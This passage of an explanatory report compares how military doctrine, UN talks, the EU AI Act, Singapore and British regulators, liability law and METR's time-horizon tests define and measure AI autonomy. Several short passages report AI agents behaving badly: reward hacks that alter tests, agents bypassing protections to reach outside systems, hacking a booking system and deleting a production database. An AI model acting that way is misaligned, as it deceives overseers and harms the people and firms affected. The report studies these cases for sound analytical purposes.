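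A pressure-triggered landmine explodes when someone steps on it, long after the soldier who laid it has left. The ICRC has called mines rudimentary autonomous weapons because whoever lays one cannot know who will set it off. The Directive excludes mines, which other treaties already restrict. It is doubtful whether a pressure-triggered mine counts as an autonomous weapon under the UN text, because a pressure plate identifies nothing beyond weight. The experts argued over the word "identify" in 2025, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recounts, and the Chair put it back into the draft the following winter. A mine triggered by the sound of a tank's engine but not a truck's would fit the UN text much better, but the Directive would still exclude it.

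The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to shoot down missiles approaching its ships. It searches, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks whether it has hit without an operator's input. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 5 kilometres in about 17 seconds, so an operator would have little time to approve a shot. The Phalanx is autonomous under both the American and the Red Cross definitions, though the Directive normally exempts this defensive use from senior review.

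The UN text adds the condition about loss of life. A gun that could shoot down a crewed aircraft meets this condition even if its navy uses it only against incoming missiles, which have no crew. The Chair of the talks explained, in a United Nations transcript, that the words "is capable of" also apply to the manner of engagement. A system's purpose and primary function are irrelevant, and the group had declined to adopt proposals based on them. SAE's driving levels, by contrast, depend on what the manufacturer intends.

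A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. Israel's Harpy, for example, homes in on radar signals. Under the Directive, such a weapon is autonomous if the crew sends it to destroy any enemy radar of a given type, because a type of target is not a specific group. It is semi-autonomous if the crew picks one radar and the weapon is meant to attack only that one.

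The UN Chair made nearly the same distinction between a class of targets and a group that the attackers have identified themselves. The definitions differ when a weapon can search for targets on its own but its owner does not intend it to. For example, an army might buy a munition whose software can search for targets but require an operator to choose every one. The Directive classifies the weapon by how the army intends it to function, while the UN text classifies it by what it can do.

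The table sets the results side by side. Most of the classifications are inferred from the wording.

| Weapon | Directive 3000.09 | Red Cross | UN paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure-triggered landmine | Excluded by name | Rudimentary autonomous weapon | Doubtful |
| Ship's missile defence | Autonomous, usually exempt from senior review | Autonomous | Autonomous if it can also kill |
| Munition sent to find any radar of one type | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous if it can kill the crew |
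| Munition able to hunt alone, but restricted to targets an operator picks | Semi-autonomous if the army intends no other use | Unclear | Probably autonomous |

The emphasis on capability may also broaden what counts as part of an autonomous weapon. Earlier UN drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded, for instance, a weather station supplying data that a missile battery can fire without. The final text requires only that they operate together. The Chair maintained that the meaning was unchanged, but Sari doubts this in the EJIL: Talk! article. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a target, another system may confirm it and a third may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Read literally, paragraph 25 could make a sensor part of an autonomous weapon merely because it is able to contribute. States might then have to give the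 sensor the legal review they give new weapons.

### What the UN talks decided in 2026

Paragraph 25 is not binding, and the experts could only recommend that the treaty's members endorse their report at a review conference in November. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report understated the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

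The conference did not open those negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account, reports that a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But decisions required consensus, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" or a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Early on Saturday 21 November, the members settled for a plan to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status they left open.

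Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, describes the result as a pledge to develop new rules within two years and attributes its weakness to Russia's opposition. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also blames the United States. Both countries have long argued that existing law is enough, and any future binding text in this forum will need their consent.

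### Functions instead of levels

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that designers stop using levels of autonomy because performance depends on how people and machines work together. Designers should instead state which functions they delegate to the computer, at what stage of a mission, and which people, from the operator to the commander, work with the computer or remain responsible. Bradshaw and colleagues later cited the Board in their case against single scales of autonomy.

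For a loitering munition, this would produce a more useful description than a number. A commander chooses the area and the type of target. The operator launches the weapon, which then flies and searches without help. When it finds a match, it may attack at once or send back a picture. The operator may be able to call off the attack until three seconds before impact, or may have no radio link. Two munitions at the same "level" could differ on all of these points.

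Treaty negotiators can accept all this and still need a threshold, because a prohibition either applies to a weapon or does not, and signatory governments must know which weapons to withdraw. Austria told the November conference's preparatory committee that a protocol should "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. ICRC (2026) likewise defended the draft of paragraph 25 as the foundation for every other provision.

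The two positions can be partly reconciled. A threshold can depend on whether one function is delegated, as the Directive's does, without ranking weapons on a scale. Rules for weapons above the threshold can then specify who must be able to do what, and when. Sari moves toward this approach by proposing that definitions depend less on the words connecting the listed functions and more on how work is divided between operator and system.

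### Human control or human judgment

The disagreement over what people must still do has produced two rival phrases. Most supporters of a treaty prefer "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. They mean that a person must understand the weapon and the situation well enough to foresee the weapon's effects, and must be able to intervene. On this view, someone who presses a button without that knowledge does not control the weapon. The German Bundestag's research paper *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026) adds that someone must be answerable for the result.

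The United States prefers the Directive's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials told the UN talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right amount of human involvement depends on the weapon and the setting. For example, a sailor exercises judgment by switching on the Phalanx when missiles are likely and civilian aircraft are not. Requiring the sailor to approve each shot could mean losing the ship. The officials also objected that an operator might control every function of a weapon yet exercise hardly any judgment, if they only approved its recommendations by reflex.

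ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the UN drafts combined the phrases into "context appropriate human judgment and control". The September report refers to control and human judgment but omits "meaningful". Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that these words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Russia accepts that people must control such weapons but wants each state to decide how. Austria insists that humans must always remain in control. The shared wording seems to settle little, since governments that disagree this much can all sign it.

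The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful. Suppose an operator launches a munition at 9:00 to find radar trucks, and at 9:40 it detects a vehicle that matches. At 9:00 the operator could check that radar trucks are lawful targets and that the area held few civilians, but could not check that particular vehicle. The ICRC holds that people must complete the verification before launch, which would probably require commanders to keep the search area small and the flight short so that what they verified remained true. Sari argues that people cannot complete it before launch, because the duty applies to the actual object attacked and so continues until something has identified that object. If he is right, the machine must do part of the checking.

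### When the machine only recommends

Many military AI systems do not fire weapons. Sari distinguishes autonomous weapons from decision-support systems, which produce assessments and recommendations for people to act on. The best-known decision-support system is Maven, software from the US company Palantir that analyses intelligence and helps officers find and prioritise targets. It helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*.

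If a person selects every target, Maven is not an autonomous weapon under any of the three definitions. The Directive expressly allows semi-autonomous weapons to suggest and rank targets as long as the operator decides which to attack. Paragraph 25 might cover software like Maven as a component if it sent targets to munitions that attacked without human approval, but not if a person approved each strike.

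Whether a system that needs human approval can be autonomous in effect depends on what the approval involves. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If a single team had approved them all, it could have done little more than read a summary of each. Twenty teams working in parallel around the clock would have had almost half an hour per target. Armies also prepare many targets long before a war, so officers may have examined some of these for weeks. An investigator cannot tell from the total how long each review took, and would need to know how long reviewers spent on each recommendation, how many they rejected, and whether they saw evidence that the software had not already filtered.

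A person can make the final decision and still add little to it. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the British inquiry found that the soldiers had about a minute to decide. In September 2026 a UK parliamentary committee concluded, about automated decisions in general, that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). Crick adds that reviewers need the authority and the time to act on their own judgment.

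A system that only makes recommendations can have high autonomy in use, even though its permitted autonomy is low. Definitions based on human intervention don't capture this, and they give armies a reason to add a human who approves a weapon's actions in name only, when the weapon would otherwise need review. Tesla's critics saw a similar incentive in the rules for level 2 cars.

One American strike in Iran hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Amodei said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

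If the target file was out of date, a careful officer relying on it might also have approved the strike, and more time would have helped only if it led someone to check a newer image. If officers ignored warnings, they had the information they needed and failed to use it. The software in effect made the choice only if people relied too heavily on AI. More than one of these explanations may be true, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026.

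## How the EU AI Act and other general rules treat autonomy

Rules for cars and weapons can focus on whether a human or the machine performs one function, such as steering or choosing a target. A general law on AI cannot rely on a single function, because it covers spam filters and medical scanners as well as agents. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, uses autonomy in two senses. Its definition of an AI system sets a minimum level of autonomy that nearly all software meets, while its rules on the most powerful models treat autonomy as an ability that a model can have to a greater or lesser degree.

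### Autonomy in the definition of an AI system

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Recital 12, part of the Act's preamble, explains the phrase as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention.

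The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, released in February 2025 and formally adopted that July, set this minimum very low. They are not binding, but they are the main official reading of the definition. The condition excludes only systems that work solely with full manual involvement. A system that needs a person to type in every input still qualifies if it produces an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly.

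Even a pocket calculator has enough autonomy by that test, since its user types 17 × 23 but does not specify the answer, 391. A thermostat does too. Both fall outside the Act because they follow only rules that people wrote, and so infer nothing. It is hard to think of software that infers its outputs but has no autonomy in this sense, so in practice the autonomy condition probably excludes nothing that the inference condition would let in. The guidelines' description of autonomy and inference as going "hand in hand" comes close to the same point.

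The guidelines also exclude some systems that infer only in a narrow way, because these have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and "adjust autonomously their output". One example is software that speeds up established optimisation methods such as linear or logistic regression. Autonomy here means something like flexibility and has little to do with human involvement. A lender that uses an old regression formula to reject loan applicants, with no human review, might therefore argue that its software is not AI, even though a neural network that only advises a loan officer clearly is. An article published by Conventus Law calls the definition opaque and criticises the guidelines for making it less clear.

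The low minimum level of autonomy in the AI Act's definition of an AI system causes fewer problems than it would in a law that imposed the same duties on every system. A system that meets the definition falls under the Act, but its duties depend on later categories, which treat a spam filter differently from a medical scanner. Most systems have few duties or none.

### Autonomy as a sign of systemic risk

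One of those categories is the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Its provider must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Commission can also designate a model whose training took fewer, using the criteria in Annex XIII.

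Most of these criteria are quantities such as parameters, training data, compute and users. One concerns the results of capability tests and includes the model's "level of autonomy", its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use, so autonomy here is a capability of the model. If a company trained a model with 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the presumption would not apply, but the Commission could cite evidence that the model completes a day's programming unaided as one reason to designate it.

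The annex gives no unit or threshold for autonomy and does not explain how to weigh it against the other criteria. It also treats autonomy as a property of the model alone, so assessors have to choose a harness before they can test anything, and a poor one will make the model look less autonomous than it is. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, offers more detail. It names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that providers must always assess, and lists the ability to operate autonomously among the possible sources of risk. But providers still cannot calculate in advance how autonomous the Commission will find their models, as they can with training compute.

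### Why the high-risk duties follow purpose

Most of the Act's requirements for finished systems apply only to high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III. These uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review's summary. A system's degree of autonomy does not put it in either category.

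The invoice agent from the opening example is therefore not high-risk, even when it pays all 400 invoices unsupervised, but software that only advises a recruiter can be.

| System | Who makes the decision | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays every invoice unsupervised | Agent | No |
| Software that rejects job applicants by itself | Software | Yes |
| Software that ranks job applicants for a recruiter | Recruiter | Yes |
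| Software that converts applications to a standard format | Recruiter | Probably not |

The main argument for this approach is that a system's purpose predicts the severity of harm better than its autonomy does. A mistaken payment costs a firm money it may recover, while a biased ranking can keep people out of work without their learning why. Purpose is also easy to document. The Act defines it as the provider's intended use, judged by the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, which an authority can read without testing the system.

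Autonomy still has some effect on classification through an exception. A system in a listed field is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a person's assessment. The exception mostly benefits providers that leave the decision to people. It never covers systems that profile individuals, so a tool that scores applicants on their likely performance stays high-risk no matter how carefully the recruiter reads the applications.

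EU data protection law takes nearly the opposite approach. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they significantly affect someone, so whether it applies depends on how autonomously a system is used. A firm could seemingly avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on each decision. The European Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score.

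### What human oversight requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. Autonomy thus has no part in making a system high-risk, but it does affect how much oversight a high-risk system needs. The people in charge must be able to:

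- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

The deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system uses faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Otherwise, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output.

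These requirements mostly concern what a person *can* do. A provider can build a screen that shows the evidence behind each recommendation and add a warning about automation bias, but it can't make the overseer look at the evidence. Bainbridge's observations about attention suggest that a warning will not keep anyone alert for long. The deployer has more influence over how closely overseers pay attention, because it decides how many cases each person must review in an hour.

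### An agent with no fixed purpose

A duty that depends on a system's purpose is hard to apply to an agent that will attempt whatever its user asks. Suppose a company sells an agent for "office work" that can read files and send email. A manager tells it to pick the best 10 of 200 job applicants and email the others. The EU AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, but recruitment became the agent's purpose only when the manager gave that instruction.

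In its guidelines, the European Commission distinguishes a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from its intended purpose, which includes the setting it is meant for. For example, a corporate assistant's objective may be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help a particular department. This example is the closest the guidelines' discussion of purpose comes to an agent, but it is not much help with agents whose task changes with every instruction.

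The answer depends largely on what the provider wrote. If its advertising mentions recruitment, the provider has to meet the high-risk requirements. If its terms rule recruitment out, the manager's employer may legally become the provider, because Article 25 gives that role to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. It is unclear whether one typed instruction is enough to change a purpose. The employer would then have to document and assess software that it did not build and cannot inspect. The original provider would normally have to help, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that this obligation does not apply if the provider expressly specified that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use can therefore move most of the burden to the customer. If the provider instead advertises its agent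 for "any office task", an authority could reasonably conclude that this includes recruitment.

Article 14 also fits such an agent awkwardly. A stop button puts a robot arm in a known state. But if the agent spends 5 seconds on each of 200 applications and the manager presses stop after 10 minutes, it will have dealt with 120 applicants and may already have emailed rejections to most of them. Stopping it spares the other 80 but doesn't recall the emails already sent. A pause before any message leaves the company would protect applicants better, though the provider would have to build it without knowing whether the agent will be sending rejections or routine messages such as lunch invitations.

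The rules on models do not fill this gap, since the extra duties for systemic risk concern large-scale harm. An agent doing ordinary bookkeeping entirely on its own could empty a firm's bank account, yet hardly any of the Act's stricter requirements may apply to it, because bookkeeping is not a listed purpose and the harm is limited to one firm.

### The amended timetable

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet in any case. The European Union postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI.

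| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definition of an AI system; first prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Two more prohibitions; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for listed uses such as recruitment (originally August 2026) |
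| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The new prohibitions cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Machinery now follows the Machinery Regulation instead of this timetable. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the extra time for marking content does not apply to the other transparency duties. An agent that phones a restaurant must therefore already make clear that it is an AI, unless that is obvious.

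The office agent can keep choosing applicants for at least another year before Article 14 applies to it. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements start, until someone significantly changes their design. Providers of agents often replace the underlying model every few months, so authorities will have to decide whether putting a new model in an old harness is a significant change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel raised a similar question about when a modified agent becomes a different one.

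### Limiting an agent's powers in Singapore

Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, which IMDA published in January 2026, starts with what an agent can access. It advises organisations to decide first whether a task suits an agent, given how sensitive the data is and whether anyone can reverse a mistake. They should then give the agent only the tools and data it needs, prescribe a procedure for it to follow where possible, and make sure someone can take it offline. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a person or department accountable for it. People should approve its work at chosen checkpoints, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions.

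For the office agent, this would mean letting it read the applications but not send email without approval. Nobody would have to determine its intended purpose, and an inspector could check its permissions in the settings. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, six national cybersecurity agencies similarly recommend using agents mainly for low-risk tasks and not giving them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems.

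However, permissions are a crude way to control high-stakes actions. An agent allowed to send email can send a rejection as well as a birthday greeting, and one allowed only to read applications can still rank them unfairly. The organisation also decides for itself which actions are high-stakes, and under a voluntary framework it faces no penalty for deciding badly.

### Responsibility without a threshold in Britain

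Britain has no general AI statute, so its regulators apply existing law. Four of them, responsible for competition, financial services, data protection and communications, work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October 2026 they issued a joint statement on personal AI agents, which act on behalf of individuals. According to DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), the statement explains how existing legal frameworks apply to these agents and what each regulator is doing. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, DRCF (2026) also set out what the regulators expect of firms that bring such agents to market.

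Under this approach, autonomy does not reduce a deployer's responsibility. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, the competition authority tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. Breaking consumer law can cost them up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Richard Nevinson of the data protection regulator said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). His office had been questioning OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about tests in which agents reportedly bypassed protections and reached outside systems. Neely stresses that these were enquiries and that nobody had been found in breach.

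This approach hardly needs a measure of autonomy. If a shop's agent refuses a refund that the law guarantees, the shop has broken the law whether or not a clerk approved the refusal, so it gains nothing by adding a clerk who approves everything. The drawback is that a business knows it is responsible but not which precautions would be enough. The employee comparison also works best when a business deploys the agent, and is less useful when a consumer's own shopping agent orders the wrong thing.

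Measures of autonomy may still be used in British practice. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper that the regulators say does not indicate policy, includes a five-level spectrum from "tool" to "autonomous actor". The law firm Ashurst describes the top two levels as largely theoretical. According to the law firm Wiggin, businesses had urged the regulators not to divide systems simply into agentic and non-agentic, and to base duties on what a system does as well as on its autonomy.

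### The liability gap for model developers

Making the deployer responsible leaves open whether the model's developer should also pay. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, published by the law site Just Security, Rossini (2026) argues that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

Model developers are hard to hold liable for harm caused by agents built on their models. For example, company A trains a model, company B builds a bookkeeping agent on it, and an accountant uses the agent, which wipes a client's records. The client can sue the accountant under their contract. The accountant can seek compensation from B, though B's terms may limit it to a few months' fees. The client and the accountant may have no contract with A. To win a negligence claim, they would have to show that A owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that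 this failure caused the loss, even though B's harness and the accountant's settings also contributed. American courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

The think tank interface calls this the "many hands" problem, and adds that it is hard to prove a harm was preventable when an agent's decisions are unpredictable. In a brief, the computing society ACM cites a case in which an agent deleted a company's entire production database. ACM found no case law that determines who is responsible for such harm, according to Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*.

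These gaps matter more where lawsuits are supposed to replace regulation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants litigation, not new rules, to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt US law covers agents that go rogue. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to hold AI companies responsible for what their systems do. In a commentary for LawAI, Weil explains that existing law does too little to deter very large harms, though courts could adjust it.

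Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company cannot pay more than it owns, so its expected payment is only $10 million. If liability were its only concern, it would not spend $50 million to remove the risk. Weil has suggested imposing punitive damages after smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger, while the company can still pay.

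Another dispute is whether liability should require fault. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to book a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Under strict liability, the agent's maker would owe compensation simply because its product caused the harm. Under negligence, the person who lost the place would have to show that the maker failed to take reasonable precautions, which probably requires access to its test records. Strict liability makes it easier for victims to get compensation, but it could make companies pay for harm they had done everything reasonable to prevent.

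The proposed AI Liability Directive was meant to make such claims easier to prove in Europe, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the renewed calls for such a directive that followed incidents, some of them during testing, before any product was on sale.

A revised Product Liability Directive will cover some of these cases for products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the maker liable for defects without proof of fault. The maker of a defective component, which could include company A, can also be liable. But the directive protects only individuals, and it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial loss. A family might have a claim if an agent deleted their photographs, but the accountant's client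 would not if it were a business.

### The case that existing law is enough

Some lawyers think all this exaggerates the novelty of AI. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that AI largely fits traditional liability law. According to the summary in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch sees distinctive problems only in complex systems and those that benefit third parties, and wants targeted refinements to the law, not an overhaul. A Stanford white paper reaches the compatible conclusion that autonomy should not by itself create a gap in responsibility, according to *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026).

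Early rulings give this view some support. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court was not persuaded that users could check the answers for themselves.

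But these were comparatively easy cases. Each company had put its own service in front of the public, and the harm came from false statements, not from actions the system took elsewhere. The rulings support the British regulators' position on deployers but do little to address Rossini's concern about developers. Herbosch's exception for complex systems may also be large, since an agent that combines one company's model, another's harness and a third's tools is presumably complex.

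Liability is harder to assign when several agents act together. California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. Srinivasan (2026), writing as a law student at Berkeley, considers that principle sound but insufficient when agents from different developers combine without anyone directly authorising it. Legislators could make every developer liable for the whole loss, divide it by fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. Suppose three developers are 50, 30 and 20% at fault for a €9,000 loss. If each is liable for the whole, the victim can collect €9,000 from any of them. If the law divides the loss by fault, the victim must collect €4,500, €2,700 and €1,800 separately, and loses whatever a bankrupt developer cannot pay. Srinivasan also calls for logs at every handoff and for identity standards, because even a complete log can't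 help a victim unless it links the agent to its developer.

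## How capability tests measure autonomy

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act treats a model's autonomy as a sign of systemic risk but gives no unit for measuring it. The best-known unit is the time horizon, which METR, a research non-profit, introduced in March 2025. It expresses a model's capability for autonomous work in terms of how long the same work would take a human. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing, without help, a software task that would take a human expert two hours.

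### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and times them as they complete tasks as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can score the result. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average would be 2.5, so one slow worker has less effect on the result.

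AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR's staff put the model in a harness, adjust the harness on practice tasks, and run the agent about six times on each test task without helping it. Afterwards, reviewers look for "reward hacks", in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the work, for example by altering the test it was meant to pass.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the passes and failures. Agents generally fail more often as tasks get longer, and METR assumes that their success rate follows an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of task length. A technical note by METR gives the formula:

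p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure picks the h and β that make the observed results most probable. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Because of the logarithm, lengthening a task from 5 to 10 minutes lowers the odds of success by the same factor as lengthening it from 5 to 10 hours.

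Suppose an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and β is 0.7 for each doubling of task length.

| Task length | Doublings from the horizon | Value inside σ | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2 below | 1.4 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 1 below | 0.7 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 above | −0.7 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 2 above | −1.4 | 20% |

An agent with a one-hour horizon can therefore be 80% reliable only on tasks of up to 15 minutes. A second agent with the same horizon but a β of 1.4 would be 80% reliable on tasks of up to half an hour. Because agents can differ in this way, METR also publishes the 80% horizon. Few firms would accept a payments clerk who failed at one task in five, but on the first agent's curve, 99% reliability would require tasks of about 38 seconds. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them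 very short.

A system with an even chance of success overall can still succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If METR's curve fully described each attempt, all of a system's attempts at a task would have the same result about 60% of the time, but they did 83% of the time. A firm can benefit from this pattern if it learns which tasks its agent fails and gives those to people, but it cannot identify them from the horizon alone.

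### From an hour to a working week

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), estimated a time horizon of a little under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best public model at the time. The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's summary of the same title (2025) suggested that agents often had the skill for each step but struggled to carry out many steps in sequence, which would explain why task length predicts failure so well.

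By January 2026 the best models were succeeding at most of the original tasks, so METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but that METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The new suite lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, although the models themselves had not changed. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR also changed its testing software and found that two of five models had scored significantly better with the old version, probably because of differences in the harness.

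Time horizon estimates are least certain for the strongest models, which are the ones regulators care about most. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. If a law had imposed duties on models with horizons above eight hours (480 minutes), nobody could have said with confidence whether Opus 4.5 was covered. Its successor, Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate. The estimate also dropped to about seven hours when METR left out the few publicly available tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR's technical note attributes the drop mostly to the estimate's sensitivity to a handful of tasks. By May, METR was warning that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

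METR published a new version on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows tenfold in a year, compared with roughly threefold at the old rate of doubling every seven months.

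METR also tested models on work that depends on judgment, and they did much worse. It asked them to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success, works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Epoch AI, a research institute, similarly found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in those two fields, and warned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. A rule based on time horizons would therefore have to specify the kind of task, since the same model may manage a week of programming but not an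 afternoon of planning research.

### What human time measures

A time horizon is informative only to the extent that the time a task takes people predicts how hard it is for an AI. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption by reanalysing METR's data with item-response theory. This method, from educational testing, uses students' right and wrong answers to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together. If weak models solve a task that takes people 25 minutes while strong ones fail a 10-minute task, the method rates the 10-minute task as harder.

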